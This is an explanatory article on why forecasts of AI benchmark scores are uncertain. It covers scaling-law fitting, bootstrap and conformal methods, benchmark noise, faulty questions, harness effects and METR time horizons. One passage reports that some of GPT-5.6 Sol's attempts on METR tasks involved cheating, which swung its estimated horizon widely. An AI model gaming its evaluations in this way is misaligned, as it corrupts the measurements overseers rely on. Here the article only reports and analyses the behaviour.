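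### Curves that fit almost equally well

Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how far such curves can diverge on four published sets of runs. The sets, of 81 to 149 runs each, come from the Apple study, Chinchilla, Llama 3 and Delphi, an open suite of models for scaling research. For each set, the researchers fitted the five-constant Chinchilla law in the usual way, starting a local optimiser from 3,125 different points and keeping the best result. They then searched for other values of the constants that fitted at least as well, and picked the curves with the highest and lowest predicted loss at 300 times the largest compute in the data.

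The compute needed to reach the same loss differed between the two extreme curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. The usual procedure stopped short of the best possible fit, so a better optimiser would reduce this spread by ruling out some of the alternative curves. But the search for extreme curves was also local, so it may have missed some that were further apart.

To separate ambiguity from poor optimisation, Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a method that can prove a fit is close to the best possible. They rewrite the law so that increasing any constant raises the predicted loss of every run in the data. For any box of possible constants, the lowest predictions are therefore at one corner and the highest at the opposite corner. If an observed loss lies outside that range, every curve in the box must miss it by at least the distance to the range. Adding up the penalties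 for these misses gives a lower bound on the fitting loss anywhere in the box. The method discards boxes whose lower bound is worse than the best fit found so far and splits the others into smaller ones.

This method takes too much computation to map the near-equal fits of the five-constant law, so Mlodozeniec and Frei applied it to a three-constant law and ten synthetic runs between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP. The two fits behind the 74.6-fold difference reported earlier had fitting losses within 0.12% of each other. At 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the curves within 1% of the best fit predicted losses from 0.120 to 0.239.

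The true loss was outside even that range. Mlodozeniec and Frei designed the data to be ambiguous by joining two power laws with different slopes and no floor, and their formula gives a loss of about 0.045 at 3 × 10²³ FLOP. When a law with one slope and a floor is fitted to such data, the change of slope looks like the start of a plateau. The best fit missed the ten runs by about 6% on average, which was a warning sign because the added noise was only 2%. The example shows that laws that fit the data almost equally well can give widely different forecasts that are all wrong, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real models.

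### Bootstrap ranges

A bootstrap estimates how much the fitted curve depends on which runs are in the sample. The forecaster draws a new sample of the same size from the existing runs, allowing repeats, then refits the curve and records its forecast. After a few hundred rounds, the middle 95% of the forecasts gives a range for the curve.

That range leaves out the new model's own scatter. In the five-run example, it is meant to reflect only the curve's standard error at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 1.34σ, not the 1.67σ that includes scatter. The omission matters more to an outsider with hundreds of models, because scatter then makes up most of the error. Adding a randomly chosen residual to each forecast would help if the new model scatters like the old ones.

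With very few runs, the bootstrap is unreliable even for the curve. With five runs, about a third of the bootstrap samples would leave out the largest run, which influences the fit most. Each refit also returns only one of the curves that fit almost equally well, so if the optimiser tends to stop in the same place, the range will be too narrow, as happened with the original Chinchilla estimates.

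A forecast can be badly wrong even when its bootstrap range is narrow. *Practical Scaling Laws* fitted several formulas to runs that used less compute and tested them on roughly the 10% that used the most, repeating each fit on 200 bootstrap samples. For small networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the Chinchilla formula's typical error was 0.331 in log loss, a factor of about 1.4. The middle 95% of the refits had errors between 0.328 and 0.334. The errors varied so little because every refit used the same formula, which cannot represent overfitting on repeated data. On the Chinchilla runs, which use each piece of data only once, the formula's error was 0.023, with a range of 0.016 to 0.027.

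### Conformal bands

Conformal prediction sets the width of the forecast band from errors on runs that weren't used to fit the curve. The forecaster measures the error on each of these m calibration runs and sorts the errors by size, smallest first. For a 90% band, the half-width is the error at position 0.9(m + 1), with the position rounded up to a whole number. The band contains at least 90% of new results on average, whatever the shape of the noise and even if the curve is wrong.

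This guarantee requires the calibration runs and the new run to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. A forecast for a much larger model breaks that condition because errors tend to grow with distance from the calibration runs. In the five-run example with normal noise, a band just wide enough to contain 95% of new runs at 10²² FLOP would contain about 86% at 10²⁴ and 74% at 10²⁶.

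*Practical Scaling Laws* recommends conformal prediction because no formula it tested was the most accurate every time. Its own eight-constant formula had the lowest median error in 16 of 18 held-out tests. Conformal prediction needs calibration runs, and suitable ones are scarce. One of the published datasets in those tests had only four held-out runs at high compute. Four runs can guarantee at most 80% coverage, and guaranteeing 95% takes at least 19.

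Errors from past forecasts that extrapolated equally far would be a better basis for a prediction interval. The Delphi suite has seven held-out runs, the largest with about 300 times the compute of the fitted ones. But these runs lie at different distances from the fitted data, and even if their errors were exchangeable, seven errors could guarantee at most 87.5% coverage.

### Bayesian forecasts with a learned prior

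A Bayesian forecast starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible curves, and gives more weight to the curves that match the data. The forecast interval therefore reflects several curves instead of only the best fit. It is difficult to choose a prior that includes realistic curves.

*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains a transformer, NSL-PFN, to predict a probability distribution for the rest of a curve from its first part. The training data are 1.6 million synthetic curves generated to represent the paper's prior. Some fall smoothly, some fall at rates that change up to three times, and others fall, rise and fall again. The paper then tests NSL-PFN on real curves, most of which show how loss or error changes with the amount of training data.

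The table compares its errors with those of LC-PFN, an earlier network for extending learning curves, and those of a broken power law fitted in the ordinary way. The errors are in log units multiplied by 100, so they are roughly percentages of the loss or error rate.

| Test curves | NSL-PFN | LC-PFN | Broken power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (72) | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Language tasks and small language models (44) | 1.9 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
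| Larger collection of language models (192) | 2.7 | 2.9 | 10.0 |
| Curves that fall, rise and fall again (16) | 3.4 | 7.1 | 4.7 |

NSL-PFN had the lowest average error in each group, but simpler methods did better on some tasks. On machine translation, NSL-PFN's error was 2.5, compared with 1.4 for a Bayesian fit of a formula that allows no breaks. Lee and colleagues suggest that those curves were so simple that allowing for complicated ones made the predictions worse.

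NSL-PFN also gave the real outcomes a higher average log-likelihood than a standard Bayesian fit of the broken power law in all four groups. Log-likelihood is log loss with the sign reversed, so it rewards both accuracy and a suitable spread. This result is good evidence that NSL-PFN's predicted distributions were useful, but it doesn't show how often a 95% interval would contain the real outcome. The tests also involved extending existing curves, which is easier than predicting the benchmark score of a new frontier model.

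### Which extra runs help most

The variance formula shows how much a sixth run would narrow the forecast in the five-run example:

| Extra run | Standard error at 10²⁴ FLOP | Standard error at 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67σ | 2.19σ |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 1.52σ | 1.89σ |
| Second run at 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.66σ | 2.18σ |
| Second run at 10²² FLOP | 1.47σ | 1.89σ |
| 10²³ FLOP | 1.37σ | 1.70σ |

The run at 10²³ FLOP helps most because it widens the range and shortens the extrapolation. A second run in the middle of the range adds almost nothing. For a forecast at 10²⁶ FLOP, a run at 10¹⁷ FLOP seems to help as much as a second one at 10²², with 1/100,000 of the compute. This holds only if the line stays straight down to that scale and the tiny model is well tuned. Otherwise, the extra run could make the forecast worse.

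Larger runs also help to identify the floor. The two invented curves differ by at most 0.5% at the original five points, but by 1.2% at 10²³ FLOP and 1.9% at 10²⁴. Repeating the smaller runs enough times could also separate the curves, but only if the errors were random. Averaging would not remove a 0.5% tuning error that recurred in every repeat, and that error is as large as the largest difference between the curves at those points.

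Repeated runs are still useful for estimating σ, but a single pair can be misleading. In one dataset used in *Practical Scaling Laws*, 18 combinations of model size and data had more than one run. The median spread between repeats was 0.027 nats, but three combinations had spreads between 0.17 and 0.36 nats.

The compute spent on hyperparameter tuning at each model size should also depend on that size's weight in the forecast. Lourie and colleagues give an example with four equally spaced sizes and a target one step beyond the largest, where the weights from smallest to largest are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. If each run takes four times as much compute as a run at the previous size, the best plan has the most runs at the smallest size but spends the most compute at the largest. The largest size gets about 0.8 times as many runs as the next one down and uses about 3.2 times as much compute in total.

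How many tuning runs a model needs also depends on how many hyperparameters matter. Lourie and colleagues calculate that 100 random settings with two important hyperparameters get as close to the optimum as 14 settings with one or 858 with three. They haven't yet tried the plan in practice. The plan also gives the second size almost no tuning because that size has zero weight. This is risky if the floor is unknown, because a forecaster needs accurate results in the middle to see how the curve bends.

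Another approach is to choose each run after seeing the previous results. Lee and colleagues started with four points on a curve and repeatedly added the one where NSL-PFN's prediction was most uncertain, which steadily improved its predictions. This rule ignores cost, so it could select a run nearly as expensive as the target. Mlodozeniec and Frei cite 2026 work by Li and colleagues that accounts for cost. Their method keeps several plausible fits and chooses the run expected to reduce the spread of their predictions at the target the most per dollar.

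### When the curve changes form beyond the data

None of these methods accounts for a change in the curve's functional form that begins beyond the largest run. The variance formula and the bootstrap both extrapolate the curve the forecaster chose. A conformal band reflects a change in form only if that change already affects the calibration runs.

A Bayesian prior can include changes in a curve beyond its visible part, but Lee and colleagues deliberately left most of them out. If a synthetic curve was falling where its visible part ended, the hidden part never contained a new break. They reasoned that almost anything could happen after such a point, so allowing for new breaks would make the intervals too wide to be useful. In one of their tests, NSL-PFN saw only the first falling part of a curve that later rose, and failed to predict the rise.

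This can happen without any change in training methods. On 60,000 MNIST images, the lowest loss that networks reached during training fell with size up to about 250,000 parameters, then rose as larger networks overfitted. A forecaster with results only from smaller networks would have seen steady improvement, and resampling those results would not have revealed the later rise.

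## Error in the measured score itself

A forecaster who knew exactly how capable a model would be could still get its reported score wrong, because a benchmark has a limited number of questions, some of them may be faulty, and a model can give different answers when asked the same question again. The software that connects the model to the test also affects the score.

### A limited number of questions

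Suppose a benchmark's questions are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. If a model would get a proportion p of the whole pool right, its score on n questions has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The table gives this error in percentage points for a model that would answer half the pool correctly. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part.

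| Number of questions | A test of that size | Standard error | 95% range for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected version | 7.6 | 35–65% |
| 198 | GPQA Diamond | 3.6 | 43–57% |
| 500 | SWE-bench Verified | 2.2 | 46–54% |

The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving it takes four times as many questions. Published error bars follow this formula. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 19% ± 6 on 48 Tier 4 problems and 38% ± 3 on 290 problems from the easier tiers, and the formula gives errors of 5.7 and 2.9 points.

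Sampling error matters more when the other errors are small. An outsider forecasting a score of 50% already faces a spread of about 12.4 points from unexplained differences between models. When independent errors combine, their squares add, so a 500-question test would raise that spread only to 12.6 points, and a 43-question test to 14.5. For a developer whose forecasts are typically off by 2 points, the sampling error of a 500-question test would be as large as all the other errors combined.

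### New questions and repeated answers

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the two kinds of randomness that the formula covers. Data noise comes from drawing one set of questions instead of another, and prediction noise comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. The total variance is the sum of their variances.

A model that has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly in half of a benchmark, and a 20% chance in the other half, has an expected score of 50%. The score on a single question has a variance of 0.25, of which 0.09 comes from differences between questions and 0.16 from answers that vary between runs. On 500 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points for one run and 1.5 points for the average of ten. More runs cannot reduce it below 1.3 points, because they reuse the same questions.

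If a model always got the same half of the questions right, every rerun would score exactly 50%. The reruns would show no error, but the score on a new set of 500 questions would still typically be off by 2.2 points.

A forecast of the score on a fixed set of questions can be more accurate than the standard error formula suggests. HumanEval has 164 questions, which gives a standard error of 3.9 points at a score of 50%, yet the Apple study's forecasts were off by an average of only 1.7 points. This is possible because the small and large models answered the same questions. If those questions happen to be easy, all the models score higher, and the fitted curve already includes that effect.

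Comparisons between models also become more precise when they are made question by question and averaged over repeated answers. Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50% on HumanEval must differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable at the 5% level if the analysis ignores that they answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. Across many tests and model pairs, Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in such paired comparisons, so repeated runs are often worthwhile.

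In *ReasonBENCH*, Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each configuration 30 times, changing nothing between runs, to measure how much the results varied. The six tasks included mathematics, programming and writing sonnets. One part of the study compared 12 models, and the other compared ten reasoning strategies, such as searching through several lines of thought, on a single small model. Shifts that raised or lowered a whole run's results accounted for 0.6% of the variance in marks on individual questions in the comparison of models, and 1.2% in the comparison of strategies. Differences between systems, tasks and questions accounted for far more.

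These percentages make reruns look more consistent than they are. When an answer flips from right to wrong, most of that change is probably counted in the residual, which makes up another 27% of the variance for models and 25% for strategies. The percentages also describe the variance of single marks, which vary much more than averages do. The variance of marks between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25, and 0.6% of that corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.9 points between whole runs. The study's confidence intervals imply a smaller standard deviation of about 2.8 points, since the median 95% interval for a score averaged over 30 runs was just under 2 points wide.

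Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model choose its most probable words every time, didn't reduce the variation. Potatmitis and colleagues suggest that the variation may come from how providers batch requests, among other causes.

### Signal and noise during training

Training adds noise too, because a developer could have stopped slightly earlier or used the data in a different order. In the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, compare this kind of variation with the differences between models:

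noise = standard deviation of one model's scores at its last few checkpoints / their average

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, across models trained with similar compute

Suppose 25 models average 40% on a test and range from 34% to 46%. The signal is the range divided by the mean, or 12/40 = 0.30. If a typical model's score has a standard deviation of 0.8 points across its last checkpoints, the noise is 0.8/40 = 0.02 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 15.

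Noise in a score can be estimated from the checkpoints of one training run, which takes less compute than repeating the run. To test this, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten differing only in their random starting values and ten only in the order of the data. Across benchmarks, the noise between checkpoints correlated with the variation from starting values (R² = 0.82) and from data order (R² = 0.86).

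The signal-to-noise ratio predicted well whether small models ranked 25 training datasets in the same order as larger ones did (R² = 0.63), but neither signal nor noise alone did. For scaling-law forecasts, the study tested only noise, using Bhagia and colleagues' ladder of small models to forecast a 13-billion-parameter model's results on 30 tasks. Tasks with noisier scores at the end of the large model's training had larger forecast errors (R² = 0.43). More than half of the variation in error between tasks was therefore unrelated to this noise, and a badly chosen curve could explain some of it.

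Noise in the measured score also limits how much we can conclude from a successful forecast. If a model's score moves by a point between checkpoints, a forecast within half a point of the final score was accurate partly by luck.

Heineman and colleagues tried three changes to the benchmarks. The most effective was to replace the usual score with bits per byte, the negative base-2 log probability of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. This change reduced the forecast error on 73% of the benchmarks. The table shows some of the largest changes, with errors given as percentages of the true value.

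| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise: usual score | Signal-to-noise: bits per byte | Forecast error: usual score | Forecast error: bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Jeopardy | 20.2 | 22.6 | 3.5% | 18.6% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 | 29.0 | 7.6% | 27.8% |

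On Jeopardy and SQuAD, the ratio improved but the forecast got much worse, so a high ratio doesn't guarantee an accurate scaling law. The errors in the last two columns are also in different quantities, because a forecast in bits per byte still has to be converted into a percentage of correct answers.

Averaging the small models' results over several checkpoints reduced the error in forecasting bits per byte on 20 of the 30 tasks. The error fell from 7.5% to 3.9% on GSM8K but rose from 7.7% to 8.9% on HumanEval.

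The third change was to keep only the parts of a benchmark with the highest ratios. Using only 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects improved the ranking of datasets by 2.6 percentage points and reduced noise in the large model's score. Faulty questions may be one reason some subjects have low ratios. An earlier audit found errors in at least 5% of questions in 20 subjects, and ten of those were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is only weak evidence, since chance alone would put about seven there. Dropping subjects also changes what the benchmark measures, so a forecast for the shorter test isn't a forecast for the full MMLU.

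### Where a benchmark can tell models apart

A benchmark works like a sensor that is accurate only within a certain range. If every question is too hard for two models, both score near zero even if one is much better. The same happens near 100% when every question is too easy. A simple version of this idea treats the score as an S-curve with noise:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(capability − difficulty))) + noise

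Difficulty is the capability at which a model scores 50%, and k sets how quickly scores rise around that point. The slope of the curve at score p is k × p(1 − p), so an error in the score translates into an error in estimated capability of roughly

error in capability ≈ error in score / (k × p(1 − p))

The error in capability is smallest at a score of 50%. The next table gives the error for a test with 500 questions, with k set to 1 so that capability is in logits. The last column converts the error into compute, using the 0.79 logits per tenfold increase in compute that Mertens and colleagues estimated for MMLU-Pro.

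| Score | Standard error in points | Standard error in logits | Equivalent factor of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | 0.09 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 0.21 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 0.45 | 3.7 |

As the score rises from 50% to 99%, its error in percentage points becomes five times smaller, while the error in the capability estimated from it becomes five times larger. Forecasts for a nearly saturated benchmark can therefore look very accurate but contain little information. A forecaster who predicts 99% for every strong model will rarely miss by much, but can't tell which model is better.

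The table includes only error from question sampling. Other noise, such as faulty marking, may not shrink near the ceiling and would make high scores even less informative. Test designers can widen the useful range by mixing easy and hard questions, but unless they add questions, fewer will be at the right level for any one model.

### Errors that more questions do not cure

The errors described so far are mostly random, so they go in both directions, shrink with averaging, and widen the forecast interval. Systematic error pushes scores in one direction, which shifts the forecast away from the result. Suppose a forecast has a standard error of 5 points. Adding 2.2 points of random error widens the 95% interval from ±9.8 to ±10.7 points. If a change in the test instead raises the new model's score by 10 points, the original ±9.8-point interval contains the result only 48% of the time.

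A systematic error that affects every model equally does little harm to a forecast for the same test, because the fitted curve already includes it. The forecast becomes less accurate when the error changes between the old models and the new one, or when it depends on how good the model is.

Faulty questions cause the second problem. If a proportion f of questions have wrong answers in the key, and the model never matches them, then

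reported score = (1 − f) × score on valid questions

If 40% of a benchmark's questions are faulty and models get no credit on them, a model that gets 20% of the valid questions right scores 12%, and one that gets 80% right scores 48%. The error grows from 8 points to 32, and scores level off at 60% instead of 100%. Using ten times as many questions with the same fault rate would not reduce this error.

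FrontierMath had roughly this fault rate for more than a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be conservative. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the final share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed seven.

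For its capability index, Epoch AI now divides old FrontierMath scores by the share of valid problems, 57% for Tiers 1–3 and 60% for Tier 4. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied that relies on secondary sources, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one. As a rough check of Epoch AI's method, dividing 35% by 0.6 gives 58%, about 14 points below the new score. Tier 4 has so few problems that this gap is only about one standard error, so it doesn't show that the method is wrong. The article also reports Epoch AI's finding that models ranked similarly on both versions, which means the old scores were more useful for comparing models than for judging how much mathematics they could do.

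Technical failures can also lower scores. Epoch AI marked three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 Tier 4 problems as wrong because Google's servers repeatedly failed to respond. The model scored 19%, but would have scored 25% if it had answered those three correctly.

Choosing the best of several results raises the measured score. Epoch AI's index uses each model's highest score across settings such as reasoning effort. This suits an index of what models can do at their best, but it also favors lucky runs. If five settings were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest would on average be 2.3 points too high.

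### The same model in two harnesses

A harness is the software that passes a test's questions to a model, gives the model tools and controls what it can remember. The harness can affect a score more than any error discussed so far. One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, scored by how efficiently the player solves them. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the organisation that runs the benchmark published two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

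ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of losing them.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
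|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 35.9 points. Across effort settings, scores vary by 45 points in the Standard harness but by only 3 in the other, so a forecaster can't correct for the harness by adding a fixed number of points.

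The effect also varies between models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two memory features raised GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but argues that these settings match how people use its products. ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as measuring different things and now publishes both scores.

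Mixing scores from different harnesses can badly distort a trend. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The gain looked like 92 points, but in the Standard harness it was 55. The other 37 points came from changing the harness and effort setting, and a curve fitted to the mixed scores would attribute them to the model.

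Published scores can change. The Next Web cites Fortune's finding that OpenAI altered five figures in its launch announcement. One was the FrontierMath score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Anyone running a backtest needs to record which version of a score they used.

### How modelling choices move METR's time horizons

Some headline measures are estimates from a fitted curve, which adds another source of error. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. METR gives each model about 230 tasks, from one second to over 20 hours long, and fits

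P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which had included a penalty on steep curves. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR then tested other reasonable choices, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with an estimated horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes:

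| Choice | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Different curve shapes | Estimates differ by a factor of about 1.5 |
| Only tasks that METR has not published | Falls to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Treating no task as longer than 8 hours | Falls by 10–15% for recent models |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | Falls to about 7 hours 38 minutes, very uncertain |

Opus 4.6's estimated horizon is sensitive because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the model, so results on short tasks help determine where the curve crosses 50%. When METR counted all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. Better results lowered the estimate because occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The curve predicted results on held-out groups of tasks best when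 it had the same slope for every model.

The drop from leaving out public tasks doesn't seem to reflect cheating or memorisation. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and almost all the difference came from a handful of optimisation problems that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Its confidence intervals account for this uncertainty, and most of the alternative estimates fall inside them.

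Errors in task lengths have a more systematic effect. METR calculates that 80% of individual completion times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Many of the tasks recorded as longest are therefore probably shorter than recorded, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Adjusting for this lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, or about two-thirds of a doubling, but barely changes the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. If the adjustment is right, the unadjusted trend is too steep at its recent end, and a forecast that extends it will be too high.

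The marking rules can matter even more than the curve. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, some of the model's attempts involved cheating. Counting those attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. More attempts at the same tasks could narrow the intervals but wouldn't settle which marking rule to use.

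## Forecasting the frontier with undisclosed inputs and changing methods

Developers of frontier models rarely publish how much compute they used, and since 2024 they have raised scores with methods that the usual estimate of training compute leaves out. Many forecasters therefore use release dates and earlier scores instead.

### What the public record contains

To fit a curve from compute to a result, a forecaster needs past models for which both figures are known. Costa looked for such models in a sample of 62 systems, using public evidence up to 12 August 2026 and taking METR's 50% time horizon as the result.

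| | Both figures | Compute only | Time horizon only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models (27) | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Open-weight models (35) | 0 | 35 | 0 |

Only seven of the 62 systems have both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Nineteen of the 27 closed models lack a compute estimate, and none of the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, has a time horizon.

Compute, data, training methods and the effort spent on answering all changed over the period covered by the seven complete cases. A line through those cases looks fairly smooth, but seven models can't show which of these changes lengthened the time horizons. Assuming that undisclosed models resemble disclosed ones to fill the gaps would also be risky, because disclosure depends on the developer, the type of release and the year.

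The record also depends heavily on METR, whose time-horizon work supplies 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. A flaw in METR's tasks or methods could therefore affect most of the evidence.

The audit is a single-author preprint. Costa chose the systems for this particular analysis, so the counts don't show how many closed models in general lack compute figures. Developers have fuller records of their own models, so the missing figures are a problem mainly for outsiders.

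### Joining an old test to its replacement

When models get close to the top of a test, researchers replace it with a harder one. A forecaster who wants a long series then has to join the two sets of scores. Costa examined two such joins, using models that had taken both tests, by fitting

g(new score) = α + β × g(old score)

where g is the chosen scale, such as logits. If β is 1, switching tests shifts every model by the same amount on that scale. If β is above 1, the new test stretches the differences between models.

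| Tests | Models | Scale | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1 | 7 | Logarithm | 1.21 |
| MMLU and MMLU-Pro | 6 | Logit | 0.98 |
| MMLU and MMLU-Pro | 6 | Probit (similar to logit) | 1.04 |
| MMLU and MMLU-Pro | 6 | Percentages | 1.31 |
| MMLU and MMLU-Pro | 6 | Logarithm | 1.98 |

For the METR versions, the 95% interval for β runs from 1.02 to 1.39. With a β of 1.21, two models whose horizons differed 16-fold on the old version would differ about 28-fold on the new one. If a forecaster continued the old series with the new figures, progress would seem to speed up at the switch even if models were still improving at the same rate.

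The difference between MMLU and MMLU-Pro scores is close to a constant shift in logits, but not in percentages. A constant shift in logits means a slope β of 1. Six models are too few to confirm this, since the interval for β runs from 0.79 to 1.16. Costa calculates that samples this small have an 80% chance of detecting a β that differs from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take 23 to 31 models scored on both benchmarks, assuming the same noise and spread of scores.

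The regressions also treat the old scores as exact, and random errors in them would tend to lower β. MMLU-Pro has different questions, more answer options and a greater emphasis on reasoning, so a link between the two tests that fits today's models may not hold for future ones.

### Compute that the usual estimate leaves out

The 6ND estimate covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Reasoning models trained this way can generate thousands of tokens working on a problem before they answer, which takes further compute with each use.

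DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 show how much a score can change while pretraining stays the same. DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model, largely through reinforcement learning. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, Epoch AI puts V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7, and the 90% intervals don't overlap. The gain equals nearly six months of progress at the recent frontier rate of 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used far more pretraining compute by outside estimates, scored lower than R1, at 137.6.

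Adding all the compute together wouldn't solve the problem, because an operation used for reinforcement learning or answering may raise scores by more or less than one used for pretraining. The value of answer-time compute also varies between models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got the same score on its Intelligence Index at maximum effort, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 78,000.

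These differences can change from one release to the next. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Cost is only a rough guide to compute, since OpenAI also lowered its token prices.

Comparisons between developers are even harder. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 at different effort settings. Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's 113. A forecast for either model would have to specify the effort setting, the set of tasks and the harness.

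### How better methods move the curve

Developers also find ways to reach the same capability with less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues estimate its speed from

capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the gain from more compute, and b rises as methods improve. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Using that value, they found that b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of

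exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 per year

This figure is very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50. The estimate is 5 from the original Llama family and 4 from Llama 2, but 20 from Llama 3.1, and Ho and colleagues don't know why it is higher. Mertens and colleagues found a gain of only 7.5-fold between periods well over a year apart, though they counted only progress that all developers shared.

Even a steady rate of progress can mislead a forecaster who looks only at compute. Suppose that frontier developers use four times as much compute each year and that their methods become six times as efficient. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 logits, as Mertens and colleagues estimate for MMLU-Pro, scores rise each year by

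0.79 × (log₁₀ 4 + log₁₀ 6) = 0.79 × (0.602 + 0.778) = 1.09 logits

An outsider who fits a line to compute alone will attribute the whole gain to the fourfold increase in compute. The fitted slope is 1.09/0.602 = 1.81 logits per tenfold increase, more than twice the true effect. With no other noise, the line passes through every past score. The table shows possible outcomes for the following year, starting from a score of 50%.

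| Growth in compute | Gain in efficiency | Forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 6-fold | 75% | 75% |
| 4-fold | 2-fold | 75% | 67% |
| 4-fold | 30-fold | 75% | 84% |
| None | 6-fold | 50% | 65% |

The past residuals are zero in all four cases, so a forecaster couldn't have used them to anticipate the three misses. Adding the release date to the regression wouldn't help, because compute rose in step with release date and the data can't separate their effects.

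### Forecasting from release dates

A model's release date is public even when its compute isn't. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* compares six ways of forecasting the best score, three from release date and three from pretraining compute. The simplest fit an S-curve directly to the score. The others first predict a measure of general ability with a straight line, then convert it to a score with an S-curve.

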